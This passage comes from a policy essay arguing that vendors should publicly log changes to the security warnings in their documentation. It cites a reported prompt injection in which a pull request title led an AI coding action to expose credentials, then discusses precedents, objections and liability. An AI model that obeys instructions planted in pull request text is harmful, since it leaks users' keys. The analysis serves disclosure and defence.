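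| New text | The action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks"; use it only on trusted pull requests | No change |
| Reason | An outside report showed that text in a pull request could expose credentials | The attack used the pull request's title; Anthropic rated it 9.4 |
| Link to the report | A reference number | Guan's *Comment and Control* |
| Affected versions | All versions since the launch on 6 August 2025 (Anthropic to confirm) | Blocking one command did not remove the wider risk |
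| Action for users | Require approval before workflows run on outside contributions; replace any keys exposed to untrusted pull requests | Search old comments and job logs for leaked keys |
| Credit | Aonan Guan, with his permission | No change |

Only Anthropic can fill in some of these entries, including the two that existing users need most, the old text and the exact date. The new text is also uncertain, because the README's current wording differs slightly from the sentence Guan quotes. Anthropic may have edited the warning again, or Guan may have quoted a message to him, and a record would show which.

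A vendor should publish a record whenever it changes what it promises a product will prevent or what users must do to stay safe, even if no report prompted the edit. Otherwise it could avoid the rule by saying the edit was already planned, which outsiders can't check. The vendor would instead enter that explanation in the record's reason field, and a reporter who knew it was false could dispute it.

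Other fields already keep comparable records. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a searchable database of safety-related changes to drug labels, with entries from 2016 onwards. Each entry gives the date and the section that changed, such as the warnings. Additions are usually marked, so a doctor can read what is new without rereading the whole label. The database doesn't generally identify the reports behind a change, so a record that gave a reason and a link for each change would disclose more. The database does have the advantage of being run by a regulator, whereas a software vendor would be logging its own edits.

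Disclosure requires only ordinary tools. HackerOne's log already stores the full text of Anthropic's bounty rules and the time they changed, to the millisecond, but it doesn't include a sentence explaining the change.

### Objections to the record

Vendors could object that a record would help attackers, who would learn from it that somebody has made an attack work. They couldn't learn that from a general warning about prompt injection, which might be routine caution. This risk is a good reason to delay the details. The Cyber Resilience Act allows a similar delay for fixed flaws, and Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details of flaws in other people's software.

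The risk of helping attackers isn't a good reason to withhold the whole record. Anyone can compare two versions of a public page, and attackers have more reason to do so than most customers. If no fix is coming, waiting for one would delay the record forever. In that case the vendor should publish the basic record with the warning, because users need to protect themselves as soon as the warning appears.

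Logging trivial edits wastes effort, so the requirement needs a threshold. Anthropic's three quick edits to its old disclosure policy shouldn't produce three records, and a corrected spelling doesn't need an explanation. But "material" is too vague a threshold, as SB 53 shows. A test based on promises and precautions is easier to apply. An edit needs a record if it would make a careful user configure the product differently or make a previously valid report invalid. Software can compare the texts, so most of the work would be writing the reason and the advice.

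A record would exist only if the vendor had decided to change its text, so a useless report would earn no public credit. That should ease the worry some vendors may have that credit could encourage publicity seekers to report every ambiguous sentence in a manual, when reviewers already receive too many weak reports. A vendor could also leave out the researcher's name and keep the rest of the record, since the researcher's motive doesn't affect whether users need the warning.

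Legal exposure is a more serious objection. A company's lawyers might fear that a customer who lost data would use the record to show that the old documentation was misleading. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety measure to prove that a product was defective or needed a warning. But they can admit it for other purposes, and a written explanation of a documentation change may not get the same protection as the change itself. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities doesn't by itself increase a company's liability, but that rule doesn't cover a public record.

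Because of this, cautious companies probably wouldn't follow the rule voluntarily. A vendor that explained its edits would take on a risk that a silent competitor avoided. The rule could still work as a legal duty on all vendors, especially if lawmakers extended the Act's protection for notices to these records. Until then, a vendor could limit its risk by recording the facts of the change without discussing fault. AWS has said publicly that a researcher's report prompted it to update its documentation.

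A mandatory record could still make warnings worse. Vendors might delay a useful warning to avoid explaining it, or publish warnings so broad at launch that they never need to add another. The Cyber Resilience Act will limit delays for the products it covers, because their instructions must describe known risks. A record can't prevent overly broad warnings, because a vendor that promises almost nothing at launch has little to withdraw later. Customers would have to notice how little the vendor had promised before they bought the product, and regulators would have to judge whether the product was secure enough despite the warnings.
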